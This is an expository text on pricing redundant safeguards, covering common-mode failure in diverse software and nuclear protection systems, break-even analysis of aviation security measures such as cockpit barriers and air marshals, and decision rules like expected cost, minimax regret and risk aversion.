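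Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had used only 1,000 inputs and had not reported a test of independence. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left little room for diversity.

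The most convincing evidence in the reply is a separate NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which one of the critics took part. It used 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and its results were also inconsistent with the programs failing independently. Groups of three failed at a rate of 0.0002, compared with 0.006 for single programs.

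The critics may still be right that a better process would reduce shared failures, since nobody had run a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs. But anyone who multiplies the failure rates of two programs is assuming that they fail independently, and both experiments that tested this assumption rejected it.

Experience in aviation is more encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight control systems have flown for a huge number of hours with apparently no critical failure where the software was diverse. A poor algorithm for filtering sensor data caused an A330 accident in 2008, but that software had no diverse backup.

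The plant's owner can calculate how much more to pay for a backup of a different design than for a second copy of the existing safeguard. Suppose the different design has the same range of plausible p as the existing one, the owner's doubts about the two designs are unrelated, and β is 0.02. The pair then fails on 0.02 × 0.0194 + (0.98 × 0.0194)² = 0.00075 of demands, so the expected loss is $75,000 a year. With two identical copies it is $292,000, so the owner could pay up to $217,000 a year more for the different design. If β stays at 0.1, the expected loss with the different design is $224,000 a year, and that design is worth $68,000 a year more than a second copy.

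Cost has long been the main obstacle to N-version programming, because writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions. The lower cost doesn't make the versions' failures independent.

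### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in England, has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on software, while the secondary is hard-wired and much simpler.

Littlewood and Rushby explain that the primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, in part because it tests its own hardware and manages its own spare channels. Nobody could plausibly claim that a program this large had no faults, so the requirement was a failure probability no worse than 0.001, and the regulator accepted a safety case on that basis. Showing even this by testing alone takes thousands of realistic demands without a failure. The owner, Nuclear Electric, also reviewed and analysed the supplier's software at length.

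The figure is in line with British practice. Regulatory guidance has limited claims for complex safety equipment to around 0.1 unless the operator can justify a lower figure. It has put the best defensible claim for a computer-based system at 0.0001. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, concluded that operators can demonstrate only quite modest reliability for software and that safety cases should not depend on more.

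Each of the two protection systems at Sizewell B has four channels and acts when two of them agree, but the extra channels did not remove the limit set by common-mode failure. According to Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, the common-mode failure rates that the analysts assigned to the systems limited the reliability claimed for them, and the random failure rates did not. The plant's $194,000 of common-cause losses reflects the same limit.

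Littlewood and Rushby say it is plainly wrong to credit the secondary system by multiplying the two failure probabilities, because a demand that defeats one system is more likely than average to defeat the other. If each system failed on one demand in 1,000, multiplying would give a joint failure probability of one in a million. The study group called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they relied on complete independence between diverse software systems. A hard-wired backup avoids shared software faults, but its designers could still have misunderstood the same dangerous condition as the primary system's designers.

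Littlewood, in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, suggested a way to credit a simple backup without assuming that the two systems fail independently, and Littlewood and Rushby develop it. They ask how likely it is that the backup has any design fault at all. If it has none, then design faults can't make both systems fail. If it has one, they assume the worst, namely that the backup fails whenever the primary does. This gives

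chance that both fail ≤ chance that the primary fails × chance that the backup is imperfect.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. Once both probabilities are known, learning that a demand is hard for the primary system gives no further information about whether the backup is free of faults. If the primary system's probability of failure on a demand is 0.001 and the backup has a 10% chance of containing a fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.0001. Hardware breakdowns add to this figure.

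If the plant's owner were 95% sure that a simple backup had no design faults, and this confidence were unrelated to the doubts about p, the bound would be 0.05 × 0.0194 = 0.00097. That is an expected loss of at most $97,000 a year, a third of the loss with two identical copies. But Littlewood and Rushby think 95% confidence is plausible only for an extremely simple system that engineers have analysed extensively.

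A simpler backup can also cover fewer faults. A government minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). Only the software-based primary system would therefore protect the reactor against the rarest faults. Partial coverage affects the price in a similar way to a beta factor. If a backup at the plant covered nine demands in ten, the remaining tenth would still have only the first safeguard, with an expected loss of 0.1 × $1.94 million, or $194,000 a year.

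British regulators still favour this arrangement. The nuclear regulator, ONR, recently assessed a Rolls-Royce design for a small reactor and judged that a hard-wired protection system had strong potential to be independent of the main one.

### When a backup makes an accident more likely

In the cases so far, a backup at worst did nothing. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that a backup can make an accident more likely. He developed the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and applied it to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004).

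One reason is that a backup makes the system more complex and can itself fail dangerously. During the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications with the base failed, the crew could report whether it still existed. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. Sagan points out that if one had, and had destroyed the base, the radar and its backup would have gone silent together, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

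Redundancy can also hide faults. When one copy fails and the other takes over, the system keeps working, and people may not notice that only one copy is left. By the formula p ≈ λτ/2, doubling the time that faults stay hidden doubles p.

Sagan's other concern is that backups can make people less careful. A guard who knows a colleague is watching the same door may watch it less closely, and managers who trust a backup may run the system closer to its limits. Adding guards also raises the chance that one of them is a thief.

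Engineers have made a similar point about complexity. Knight and Leveson mention that redundancy can lower a system's overall reliability because it adds components.

Sagan's evidence is mainly detailed cases, which show that backups can cause danger but not how often, because they don't count the accidents that backups prevented. His argument is most persuasive where the backup can start an accident by itself, where people know about it and can reduce their own effort, or where the existing protection is already so good that another copy adds little. It is much weaker for a backup like a second relief valve that sits in a separate place, is tested on a fixed schedule, and can't do much harm by opening at the wrong time.

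A price can include these effects:

net yearly worth = expected loss prevented − (yearly chance that the backup causes the disaster × loss) − expected loss from relaxed effort − cost of false alarms.

With β at 0.1, the plant's second copy prevents $1.65 million of expected loss a year. It would do more harm than good only if it caused a billion-dollar disaster more often than about once every 600 years. The third copy prevents only $90,000 a year, so causing one such disaster about every 11,000 years would cancel its benefit.

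The effect is similar if the staff maintain every copy less carefully after a new one arrives. The second copy would still reduce the expected loss unless each copy's failure probability rose to about 3.6 times its former level. For the third copy, a 40% rise would cancel the whole benefit, and a 5% rise would make it a bad purchase at $80,000 a year. Few owners could measure a 5% change in a failure probability they know only to within a factor of a hundred.

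## Sensitivity tables and break-even prices

The plant's owner knows p only to within a factor of a hundred and has little evidence about β, the share of failures that disable both copies. The owner can proceed without settling either number by using a sensitivity table, which repeats one calculation across the plausible values of its uncertain inputs and shows which of them would change the choice.

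### The plant's options across the range of p

The table below shows the total yearly cost of each option, which is its price plus the remaining expected loss, in thousands of dollars. The figures are again illustrative. The price is $300,000 a year for the second copy and $600,000 a year for the assured safeguard, and β is 0.1.

| If p is | Keep the one safeguard | Add a second copy | Replace with the assured safeguard | Cheapest |
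|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 310 | 700 | Keep |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 408 | 700 | Second copy |
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 673 | 700 | Second copy |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2,110 | 700 | Assured |

To fill in a row, the owner treats p as known. Keeping the one safeguard costs $100 million × p. Adding a second copy costs its price plus $100 million times the chance that both copies fail, which comes from the beta-factor formula. If p is 0.03, that chance is 0.003729, so the total is $300,000 + $372,900 = $672,900. The assured safeguard has a known failure probability of 0.001, so its cost is the same in every row.

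The cheapest option changes twice as p rises, and the owner can find both change points by setting two costs equal. In thousands of dollars, keeping the safeguard and adding a copy cost the same when

100,000p = 300 + 100,000 × (0.1p + 0.81p²),

which gives p ≈ 0.0033. Adding a copy and buying the assured safeguard cost the same when the right-hand side equals 700, which gives p ≈ 0.032. The owner therefore doesn't need an exact value of p, only a judgment about which of three ranges it lies in. Under the belief used so far, there is a 40% chance that p is below the first change point, a 50% chance that it is between the two and a 10% chance that it is above the second. Choosing one option under that belief takes a further step, which weights the rows by their probabilities.

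A change point shows where the cheaper option changes, but not how much money the wrong choice would lose. If p is 0.03, the second copy is cheaper than the assured safeguard by only $27,000 a year, so an owner who picks the wrong one loses little. If p is 0.1, the assured safeguard is cheaper by $1.41 million. The last column does not show this difference.

The owner can then vary β in the same way. The second change point falls from 0.044 when β is 0.05 to 0.019 when β is 0.2. The first rises only from 0.0032 to 0.0038, because near that point a pair of copies fails so rarely that its cost is nearly all purchase price. So research into β would help the owner only if p is probably around 0.02 to 0.04. The exception is when β is above about 0.57, because then a second copy is not the cheapest option at any p.

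### Solving for the unknown input

An analyst can use break-even analysis when the owner can't give even a plausible range for an input. The analyst solves for the input value at which a purchase exactly pays for itself, and the decision maker judges whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. The plant's change points are break-even values of p.

When the unknown is how often danger arises, the answer is the break-even probability, the lowest chance of the dangerous event at which a safeguard of given cost pays for itself:

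break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss × reduction in the chance that protection fails).

If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, a second copy reduces the plant's chance of failure on a demand from 0.01 to 0.001081. If the copy costs $300,000 a year and a failure would cost $1 billion, the copy breaks even at 0.034 demands a year, or about one every 30 years. The owner expects one demand every ten years, so the copy would still be worth buying if that estimated rate were nearly three times too high.

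The break-even result depends on what the purchase is compared with, and an expensive safeguard can easily pass if the test leaves out a cheaper alternative. Compared with the single safeguard, the assured one breaks even at one demand every 15 years, so it also passes. But it costs $300,000 a year more than a pair of copies and lowers the failure probability by only a further 0.000081, so it would need 3.7 demands a year to justify the extra money.

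### Barriers, armed pilots and air marshals

*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) applies break-even analysis to three ways to stop hijackers from crashing an airliner into a building, as on September 11, 2001. The first is a secondary barrier, a light gate that the crew closes across the aisle before opening the cockpit door. Airlines serving the United States have had hardened cockpit doors since 2003, but pilots open them in flight for meals and lavatory breaks. The second is a federal program that trains volunteer pilots to carry guns, and the third is air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers.

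The analysis treats security as a series of layers and assigns each one a chance of stopping an attack on its own.

| Layer | Assumed chance of stopping a hijacking |
|---|---|
| Each of 11 checks before boarding | 10% |
| Passengers | 5% |
| Flight crew | 10% |
| Other law enforcement officers on board | 1% |
| Hardened cockpit door | 75% |
| Secondary barrier | 75% |
| Air marshals | 10% |
| Armed pilots | 25% |

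Without the last three layers, and if the others work independently, the chance that an attack gets through is

0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.066,

so existing security stops about 93% of attempts. A barrier would stop three quarters of the remaining 6.6%, which is a risk reduction of 5 percentage points.

The percentages are judgments, and Stewart and Mueller tried to lean in favour of the three measures. According to press reports, marshals are on fewer than 5% of flights. Stewart and Mueller assume 10%, because marshals concentrate on flights thought to be risky, and they assume that marshals on board almost always succeed. They give airport checkpoints a 10% chance of stopping a hijacker, although other researchers had estimated 50% or more. Low figures for the existing layers leave more risk for the new ones to remove.

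Barriers cost the least, at $13.5 million a year, based on about $30,000 each for some 6,000 aircraft, spread over 20 years. The armed-pilot program costs $22 million a year. Marshals cost $1.2 billion a year, including $250 million in revenue that airlines lose on the free seats. The loss from a successful attack ranges from $10 billion, for a crash like the one at the Pentagon, to $100 billion, half the upper estimate for all the damage of September 11, with a central figure of $50 billion.

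The last column of the next table recomputes each break-even point without rounding the risk reduction first.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Risk reduction, in points | Break-even attacks per year, as published | Break-even attacks per year, unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | $13.5 million | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0054 |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 | 0.02 | 0.027 |
| Air marshals | $1,200 million | 1 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

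Barriers pay for themselves if the chance of an attack is above about 0.5% a year, or one attack in 200 years, while marshals break even only at 2.4 attacks a year. Rounding made marshals look more effective than they are in the model, where they reduce risk by only 0.66 points.

The 0.5% is the yearly chance of an attempt that would succeed if there were no security, because the 5 points are a share of all attempts, including those that other layers would stop. If we count only the attempts that would get past every other layer, barriers break even at 0.036% a year, or one attempt in about 2,800 years.

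Stewart and Mueller give two kinds of sensitivity table. One shows how a measure's risk reduction changes with the assumptions about the layers. The barrier's risk reduction falls from 5 points to 3 if the barrier is half as effective as assumed, or if checkpoints catch 50% of hijackers. It rises to 9 if every check before boarding is half as effective as assumed. If the hardened door is half as effective, the published figure is 15, though the model's formula gives about 12. Someone who doubts the rest of airport security should therefore value the barrier more, just as the plant's owner values a third copy more when the first two look unreliable.

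The second kind of table gives the break-even point for each combination of risk reduction and loss. The figures below are from these tables, converted to attacks per century.

| Measure and risk reduction | $10 billion loss | $50 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $200 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers, 3 points | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Barriers, 5 points | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
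| Barriers, 15 points | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Marshals, 1 point | 1,200 | 240 | 120 | 60 |
| Marshals, 2 points | 600 | 120 | 60 | 30 |

The break-even ranges for barriers and marshals don't overlap. Marshals need 30 attacks a century to break even on the most favorable assumptions, while barriers need only 4.5 on the least favorable. The ranking therefore holds across the table, although the break-even point for each measure varies by a factor of 40 or more.

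The decision maker has to judge whether either figure is plausible, but there is some evidence to go on. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, found no terrorist attempts on airliners in the United States between 2002 and 2017. If attempts came at random at an average rate of 0.19 a year, the chance of seeing none in sixteen years would be only about one in twenty. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.19, far less than the 2.4 needed for marshals to break even. But the record is consistent with a rate of either 0.1% or 5%, so it doesn't settle the case for barriers.

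A supporter of the marshals could answer that they flew throughout those years and may be the reason nobody tried. That deterrent effect would have to be very large. At 0.19 attacks a year and a $50 billion loss, marshals would have to lower the risk by about 13 percentage points to pay for themselves, and in the model the other layers leave only 6.6 points to remove.

Stewart and Mueller's earlier study, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, measured cost per life saved and ranked the measures similarly. Marshals cost $180 million per life saved and hardened doors about $800,000, while US regulators typically accept $1 million to $10 million.

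### The price of a package

Stewart and Mueller also priced a combination: barriers on every aircraft, twice the budget for armed pilots, and a 75% cut in the marshals. This would cost $357.5 million a year and reduce the risk by 5.8 points. It would break even if the yearly chance of an attack were 12%. Keeping all the marshals would cost another $900 million a year and raise the reduction to only 5.9 points.

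The package's 12% break-even point is mostly due to the $300 million for the remaining marshals. Without any marshals, the package would cost $57.5 million and still reduce the risk by 5.8 points, so it would break even at 2%. By the model's arithmetic, the spending on marshals would break even only if there were about 29 attacks a year.

Armed pilots also look worse as part of a package. On their own they break even at 2.7% a year. Once barriers have removed three quarters of the remaining risk, the pilots can prevent only a quarter as much, and they break even at about 11%. Testing each measure against today's security and recommending every one that passes will therefore overstate their combined value. It is safer to add the cheapest measure first and recalculate before considering the next.

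### What the US regulator has required

In 2018 Congress ordered the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require secondary barriers on new airliners. The FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) set out the rule and estimated its cost at $35,000 per barrier and $20.3 million a year including training. Its break-even calculation contains an instructive mistake.

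The FAA put the loss from one hijacked aircraft at $35.7 billion. It divided the present value of about fifty years of costs, $236.5 million, by this loss and called the result, 0.66%, the break-even chance of an attack per year. A member of the public pointed out that a yearly probability requires a yearly cost. Dividing the yearly cost of $20.3 million by $35.7 billion gives 0.057%, or one attack in about 1,760 years. The FAA rejected the correction and noted that the same person had called barriers cost-effective at 0.7%, close to its own figure. But the commenter's arithmetic was right. The FAA's break-even probability was more than eleven times too high, which made barriers look harder to justify than they were.

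Both figures assume that barriers stop every attack, even in the first 25 years, when only part of the fleet would have them. The corrected 0.057% is still close to the 0.036% that Stewart and Mueller's numbers give when one counts only the attacks that other layers would miss. Airbus told the FAA that $50,000 per barrier was more realistic than $35,000. If all costs rose in that proportion, the break-even chance would still be only 0.08%.

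The rule covers aircraft built after August 25, 2025. According to Airways, an aviation magazine, a barrier must delay an intruder for at least five seconds, long enough for the crew to close and lock the cockpit door. The FAA gave airlines an extra year to comply because, as Safety+Health reported, manufacturers still had to certify and install the equipment. Most exemptions ended on July 31, 2026, according to Infobae's *La segunda barrera que nació del 11-S* (2026). JetBlue asked for another year because Airbus had no certified barrier ready for the A220, according to AVweb's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay*, and FlightGlobal reports a similar request from Horizon Air. A price of $35,000 per barrier does not account for any of these delays.

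Older aircraft are still exempt. The pilots' union expects US airlines to receive more than 150 new aircraft with barriers by the end of 2026, out of a fleet of about 5,900. A 2024 law directs the FAA to extend the requirement to existing aircraft within 36 months of an advisory committee's report, which means by about August 2028. That report, the FAA's *Secondary Flightdeck Barrier on Commercial Passenger Aircraft Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2025), recommends giving airlines at least eight years after the new rule to fit the barriers, though the committee's members didn't agree on every recommendation.

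The committee's cost-benefit group criticised Stewart and Mueller, as well as the FAA, for giving a single break-even point for all aircraft. It concluded that barriers on regional aircraft do not reach the required threshold. The criticism is fair, because an average can hide a group of aircraft for which barriers are a poor purchase. If a small jet could do a tenth of the damage of a large one, an attack would have to be ten times as likely for its barrier to pay for itself. Pilots may also open the door less often on short flights.

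### Layers that fail together

The layer model multiplies failure probabilities as if the layers were independent, but a skilled team of hijackers can be harder for every layer to stop, just as some demands are hard for every program. A team that can deceive the intelligence services may also be better at getting weapons through a checkpoint and at rushing an open door.

Stewart and Mueller accept that independence may not always hold and call their model a starting point. They defend the assumption more firmly in their 2018 study, which finds that 18 layers together stop 93.1% of attempts to bring down an airliner with a bomb. They argue that most layers are independent, since a sniffer dog works the same way whether or not a marshal is on board. They concede that passengers who know about a marshal may be slower to tackle a bomber. They also argue that dependence would hardly matter, because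 doubling or halving the assumed rates has little effect on the total.

This last reply is weaker than it looks, because the value of a further layer is proportional to the share of attacks that succeed. If all the checks before boarding are half as effective, the share stopped falls only from 93.1% to 85.6%, but the share that succeeds rises from 6.9% to 14.4%. The break-even price of a further layer therefore roughly doubles.

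Extreme dependence in the hijacking model would mean that the eleven checks before boarding all catch the same 10% of attackers, so together they stop 10% instead of 69%. The share of attacks that gets past existing security would then rise from 6.6% to 19%. Barriers would break even at about a 0.2% chance of an attack each year instead of 0.5%, and marshals at 1.3 attacks a year instead of 3.6. Both measures would become more valuable, but marshals would still fall far short of breaking even.

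Dependence between the barrier and the cockpit door, by contrast, weakens the case for the barrier. If most hijackers who can beat the door are also fast enough to beat the barrier, the barrier adds little. If it stops only a tenth of them, it breaks even at about 4% a year, or one attack in 25 years, and the choice becomes close. This is a real concern because trials described in the 2013 study suggest that a trained team may need only seconds to reach the flight deck. The trials also found that crew members who blocked the aisle without equipment did not perform satisfactorily. The independence assumption therefore matters more to the case for barriers than to the case against marshals, which it affects little.

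### Attackers who adapt

Terrorists can study a new safeguard and look for a way round it, whereas a valve doesn't fail more often because its owner has bought a second one. For this reason, some risk analysts have argued that probability models are poorly suited to terrorism. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are less capable than these critics suppose. They cite interviews in which officials in Spain and Britain describe militants who plan poorly and learn slowly. Stewart and Mueller also say that terrorists' choice of targets is close to random from the defender's point of view. They admit that their results describe only present conditions.

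The 2018 study directly models some ways terrorists could adapt. If they trick an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb, intelligence, policing and the no-fly list may all miss it. Assuming those layers stop nothing reduces the share of attacks stopped from 93.1% to 88.6%. But the bomb then needs a timer or a pressure trigger, which makes it more likely to fail, and allowing for this raises the share to 91.2%. If an airport worker hands the bomb over beyond the checkpoint, the share is 88.3%. Stewart and Mueller conclude that adapting doesn't dramatically improve the terrorists' odds. But in the airport worker case, the terrorists' chance of success rises from about one in 15 to about one in nine, which would make the layers that still work considerably more valuable.

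They add that the attackers' most sensible adaptation would be to attack something other than airliners. Scenarios limited to airliners can't account for this. If a barrier sends attackers to another target, its benefit is the difference between the two losses. If hijackers who would have caused $50 billion of damage cause $10 billion elsewhere, the barrier's benefit falls by a fifth, and its break-even point rises from 0.54% to 0.68% a year. If they could always find an equally damaging target, no barrier would be worth its price.

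Attackers' ability to adapt matters more when only some aircraft have barriers. If about 2.5% of the fleet has them and attackers choose flights at random, the country gets about 2.5% of the benefit for 2.5% of the cost. But passengers can see the barriers, and if attackers avoid aircraft that have one, the benefit is almost nothing until nearly every aircraft is equipped. This is a reason to fit barriers to older aircraft, and a break-even calculation with a fixed attack rate leaves it out.

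### Ranges and thresholds chosen by the analyst

A member of an advisory group working on standards for the barriers gave the group a 2019 briefing note by Stewart and Mueller that estimated the benefits. The FAA later declined to endorse the note, objecting that it gave airport checkpoints a 15% chance of stopping a hijacker where other researchers had estimated 50%, and that such estimates were too uncertain to rely on. A public commenter on the rule replied that any estimate of risk is partly subjective.

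In the layer model, raising the checkpoint figure from 15% to 50% reduces the attacks that reach the later layers by about 40%, which raises a barrier's break-even point by a factor of 1.7. The disagreement over the checkpoint figure would therefore affect the decision only if the chance of an attack were already close to the break-even point. The FAA could have made this calculation instead of setting the estimates aside. Its own method assumed that barriers are 100% effective, which is also a judgment and a less plausible one.

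The choice of pass mark can matter more than the choice of range. The 2018 study assumes a 15% yearly chance of an undeterred bombing attempt and a $25 billion loss. On those assumptions, each dollar spent yields a benefit of $0.69 for police and FBI work, $0.69 for the mobile patrol teams and $0.44 for sniffer dogs. All three layers cost more than they save, but Stewart and Mueller class them as acceptable because they set the pass mark at $0.33. They base that mark on British safety guidance, under which an owner should adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Checkpoint screening, at $0.15, and marshals, at $0.02, still fail.

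A reader who prefers a pass mark of one dollar would reject three measures that the study accepts. The marshals would fail by a factor of more than ten under either rule. However, the 2018 study mentions earlier work in which the same researchers found a 48% probability that a very risk-averse decision maker would still want to keep the marshals, even if the chance of an attack was only 1% a year. The researchers considered this degree of caution rare among government agencies.

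### Inputs that move together

Many sensitivity tables change one input at a time, which can hide combinations that would change the decision. Suppose the plant's owner starts with a p of 0.01 and a β of 0.1, where a second copy is the cheapest option at $408,000 a year. If only p rises, to 0.03, the second copy costs $673,000 and is still cheaper than the assured safeguard at $700,000. If only β rises, to 0.2, the second copy costs $506,000 and is still the cheapest option. But if both rise together, the second copy costs $958,000 and the assured safeguard is better.

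The failure rate p and the shared fraction of failures β could well rise together. A careless maintenance crew makes each copy fail more often, and if it services both copies, it probably also raises the share of failures they have in common. The owner can cover the case where both rise by filling in every cell of a table with p on one side and β on the other.

The barrier study has a similar gap. Its tables vary risk reduction and loss together, but the lowest risk reduction, 3 percentage points, comes from changing one layer at a time. If checkpoints stop 50% of hijackers and the barrier is also half as effective as assumed, the reduction is only 1.4 points. With a $10 billion loss, the barrier breaks even at an annual attack probability of 9.8%, about twice the worst figure in the published table.

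Changing inputs together can also narrow the range. A fast, well-trained team would weaken both the door and the barrier. Halving only the door's effectiveness lowers the barrier's break-even point to about 0.2%, and halving only the barrier's effectiveness raises it to about 1.1%. Halving both gives 0.43%, close to the original 0.54%, because a weaker door leaves more attacks for the barrier to stop.

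A common remedy is to have a computer draw random values for all the inputs at once, many thousands of times. Stewart and Mueller did this in an earlier study of full-body scanners, which they found needed between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year to be cost-effective with 90% certainty. They chose not to do it for barriers and marshals because there was too little data on how well each layer works, and in 2018 they reported that random draws and single estimates lead to similar conclusions. Random draws cover combinations that a simple table leaves out. But if the program draws each input separately, it ignores that a careless crew affects both p and β, so the bad combinations come up too rarely. The analyst still has to decide which inputs share a cause and draw those together.

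## What it is worth to hedge or to test first

The cheapest option in the plant's cost table changes as p rises, and the owner has to buy without knowing which row applies. The owner can use a rule for choosing under uncertainty, or pay to learn more about p first. The plant's figures are again illustrative, with β at 0.1.

### Expected cost and the price of a hedge

The simplest rule is to multiply the cost in each row by the probability of that row, add up the results, and choose the option with the lowest total. The owner's belief is the same as before: 40% that p is 0.001, 30% that it is 0.01, 20% that it is 0.03 and 10% that it is 0.1. For the second copy, in thousands of dollars a year,

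0.4 × 310 + 0.3 × 408 + 0.2 × 673 + 0.1 × 2,110 = 592.

The same calculation gives an expected cost of $1.94 million for keeping the one safeguard and $700,000 for the assured one, so the second copy has the lowest expected cost. Buying the assured safeguard instead raises the expected cost by $108,000 a year. This increase is the hedging cost, which the owner accepts to limit the loss in bad cases.

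The $108,000 is a net figure. When p is 0.03 or lower, the assured safeguard costs more than the copy, which adds $249,000 to its expected cost. When p is 0.1, which has a 10% probability, it costs $1.41 million less, which subtracts $141,000. The hedge is therefore like an insurance policy that pays back 57 cents for each dollar of premium. For the net $108,000, the yearly chance of a disaster falls from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 10,000.

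An owner who buys many safeguards will probably pay less in total by minimizing expected cost than by following any other rule, since good and bad surprises tend to cancel out. They cancel less if the owner installs the same make of safeguard at fifty plants, because a poor make would be poor at all of them. The rule also treats one loss of $1 billion as no worse than a thousand losses of $1 million, but a company bankrupted by the single loss would not be around to benefit from later good surprises.

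The ranking also depends on the 10% probability that the owner gives to the worst case. If that probability rises to about 16% or more and the others shrink in proportion, the assured safeguard has the lower expected cost, and few engineers could show that 10% is a better estimate than 16%.

### Choosing by regret

An owner who doesn't trust the probabilities can compare the choices by regret, which is how much more a choice cost than the best choice would have, once the truth is known. The table shows regret in thousands of dollars a year.

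| If p is | Keep the one safeguard | Add a second copy | Replace with the assured safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 210 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 592 | 0 | 292 |
| 0.03 | 2,327 | 0 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 9,300 | 1,410 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 9,300 | 1,410 | 600 |

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the assured safeguard. The rule suits engineers who agree on the range of p but not on how likely each value in that range is. It also suits a manager who will be judged afterwards against whatever would have worked best.

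Its weakness is that an unlikely case counts as much as a likely one. The assured safeguard wins whenever the highest p on the owner's list is above about 0.065, even if the owner gives that value a probability of one in a million. If the list stops at 0.03, the copy wins. People who disagree about the probabilities will then argue about which values to list, which makes their disagreement harder to see.

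The choice can also depend on an option the owner would never take. Suppose the assured safeguard's price rises to $1.05 million a year, for a total cost of $1.15 million. Its largest regret is then $1.05 million, which occurs when p is 0.001 and keeping the single safeguard would have cost only $100,000. The copy's largest regret is $960,000, so the rule picks the copy. If a regulator now forbids plants with a single safeguard, the assured safeguard's largest regret falls to $840,000 and the rule picks it instead. The choice changes even though neither product has changed and the owner would not have kept the single safeguard, whose largest regret was almost $9 million.

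### Risk aversion

A risk-averse owner would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a gamble. A rule based on risk aversion leaves the probabilities unchanged but gives extra weight to large losses, and the owner has to decide how much.

The assured safeguard costs $300,000 a year more than the copy and lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.000192, so it breaks even at a loss of $1.56 billion ($300,000 ÷ 0.000192). It is worth buying for an owner who treats the billion-dollar disaster as a loss of more than $1.56 billion.

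A common model of risk aversion counts a rare loss L as if it were

R × (e^(L/R) − 1),

where R is the owner's risk tolerance. This is roughly the sum for which the owner would just accept a coin toss that wins R or loses half of R. If R is $5 billion, a loss of $1 billion counts as $1.11 billion, and the copy remains the better purchase. If R is $500 million, the same loss counts as $3.2 billion and the assured safeguard is better. The two tie when R is about $1.2 billion. The owner can therefore ask whether the company would accept an even chance of winning $1.2 billion or losing $600 million. If it plainly would not, the hedge is worth its price.

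This is a better reason to hedge than minimax regret, because the owner has to say how bad the loss is and still uses the evidence about p. But it is hard to decide whose risk tolerance to use. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies may be less cautious than the plant's managers, and a government can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $500 million may even count the disaster as a $500 million loss and leave its neighbors to bear the rest. At that figure it would still buy the copy, which pays for itself if the disaster costs more than $182 million, but it would not hedge further.

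### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

The effect of risk aversion also depends on the kind of safety spending. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972) distinguish self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. A second relief valve is self-protection, while a blast wall that limits the damage from an explosion is self-insurance.

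More cautious owners find self-insurance more attractive because it moves money from good outcomes to bad ones. Self-protection costs money in both, so an owner who pays for it and still suffers the loss is worse off than if they had suffered the same loss without paying. A more cautious owner may therefore spend more or less on self-protection.

Suppose a shopkeeper has $110,000 and faces a 50% chance of losing $100,000. A $9,000 alarm would lower the chance to 40%. This prevents $10,000 of expected loss, so a shopkeeper who cares only about expected cost would buy the alarm. A risk-averse shopkeeper, for whom every halving of wealth hurts equally, would not. Without the alarm, the bad outcome leaves $10,000. With it, the bad outcome leaves only $1,000 and is still 40% likely. The same risk-averse shopkeeper would pay $9,000 for a fireproof safe that cut the possible loss to $80,000, although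 the safe also prevents $10,000 of expected loss.

The effect is negligible for the plant, because the disaster is rare and the copy's price is tiny compared with the loss. In the model of risk aversion above, only an owner with a risk tolerance below about $160,000 would refuse the copy for this reason, and no one who runs a billion-dollar plant is that cautious. The effect matters more when a safeguard is expensive and leaves a large chance of failure.

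Ehrlich and Becker also consider market insurance, which tends to replace spending on limiting the loss, since both reduce what the buyer loses when something goes wrong. But it can encourage spending on lowering the chance of a loss if the insurer charges careful customers less.

### What it would be worth to know p

Before paying for a hedge, the owner could ask what it would be worth to know p exactly. With that knowledge, the owner would choose the cheapest option in each row of the cost table. The expected cost, in thousands of dollars, would be

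0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 408 + 0.2 × 673 + 0.1 × 700 = 367.

This is $225,000 a year less than the $592,000 expected cost of buying the copy now, so no test of p can be worth more than $225,000 a year to an owner who decides by expected cost.

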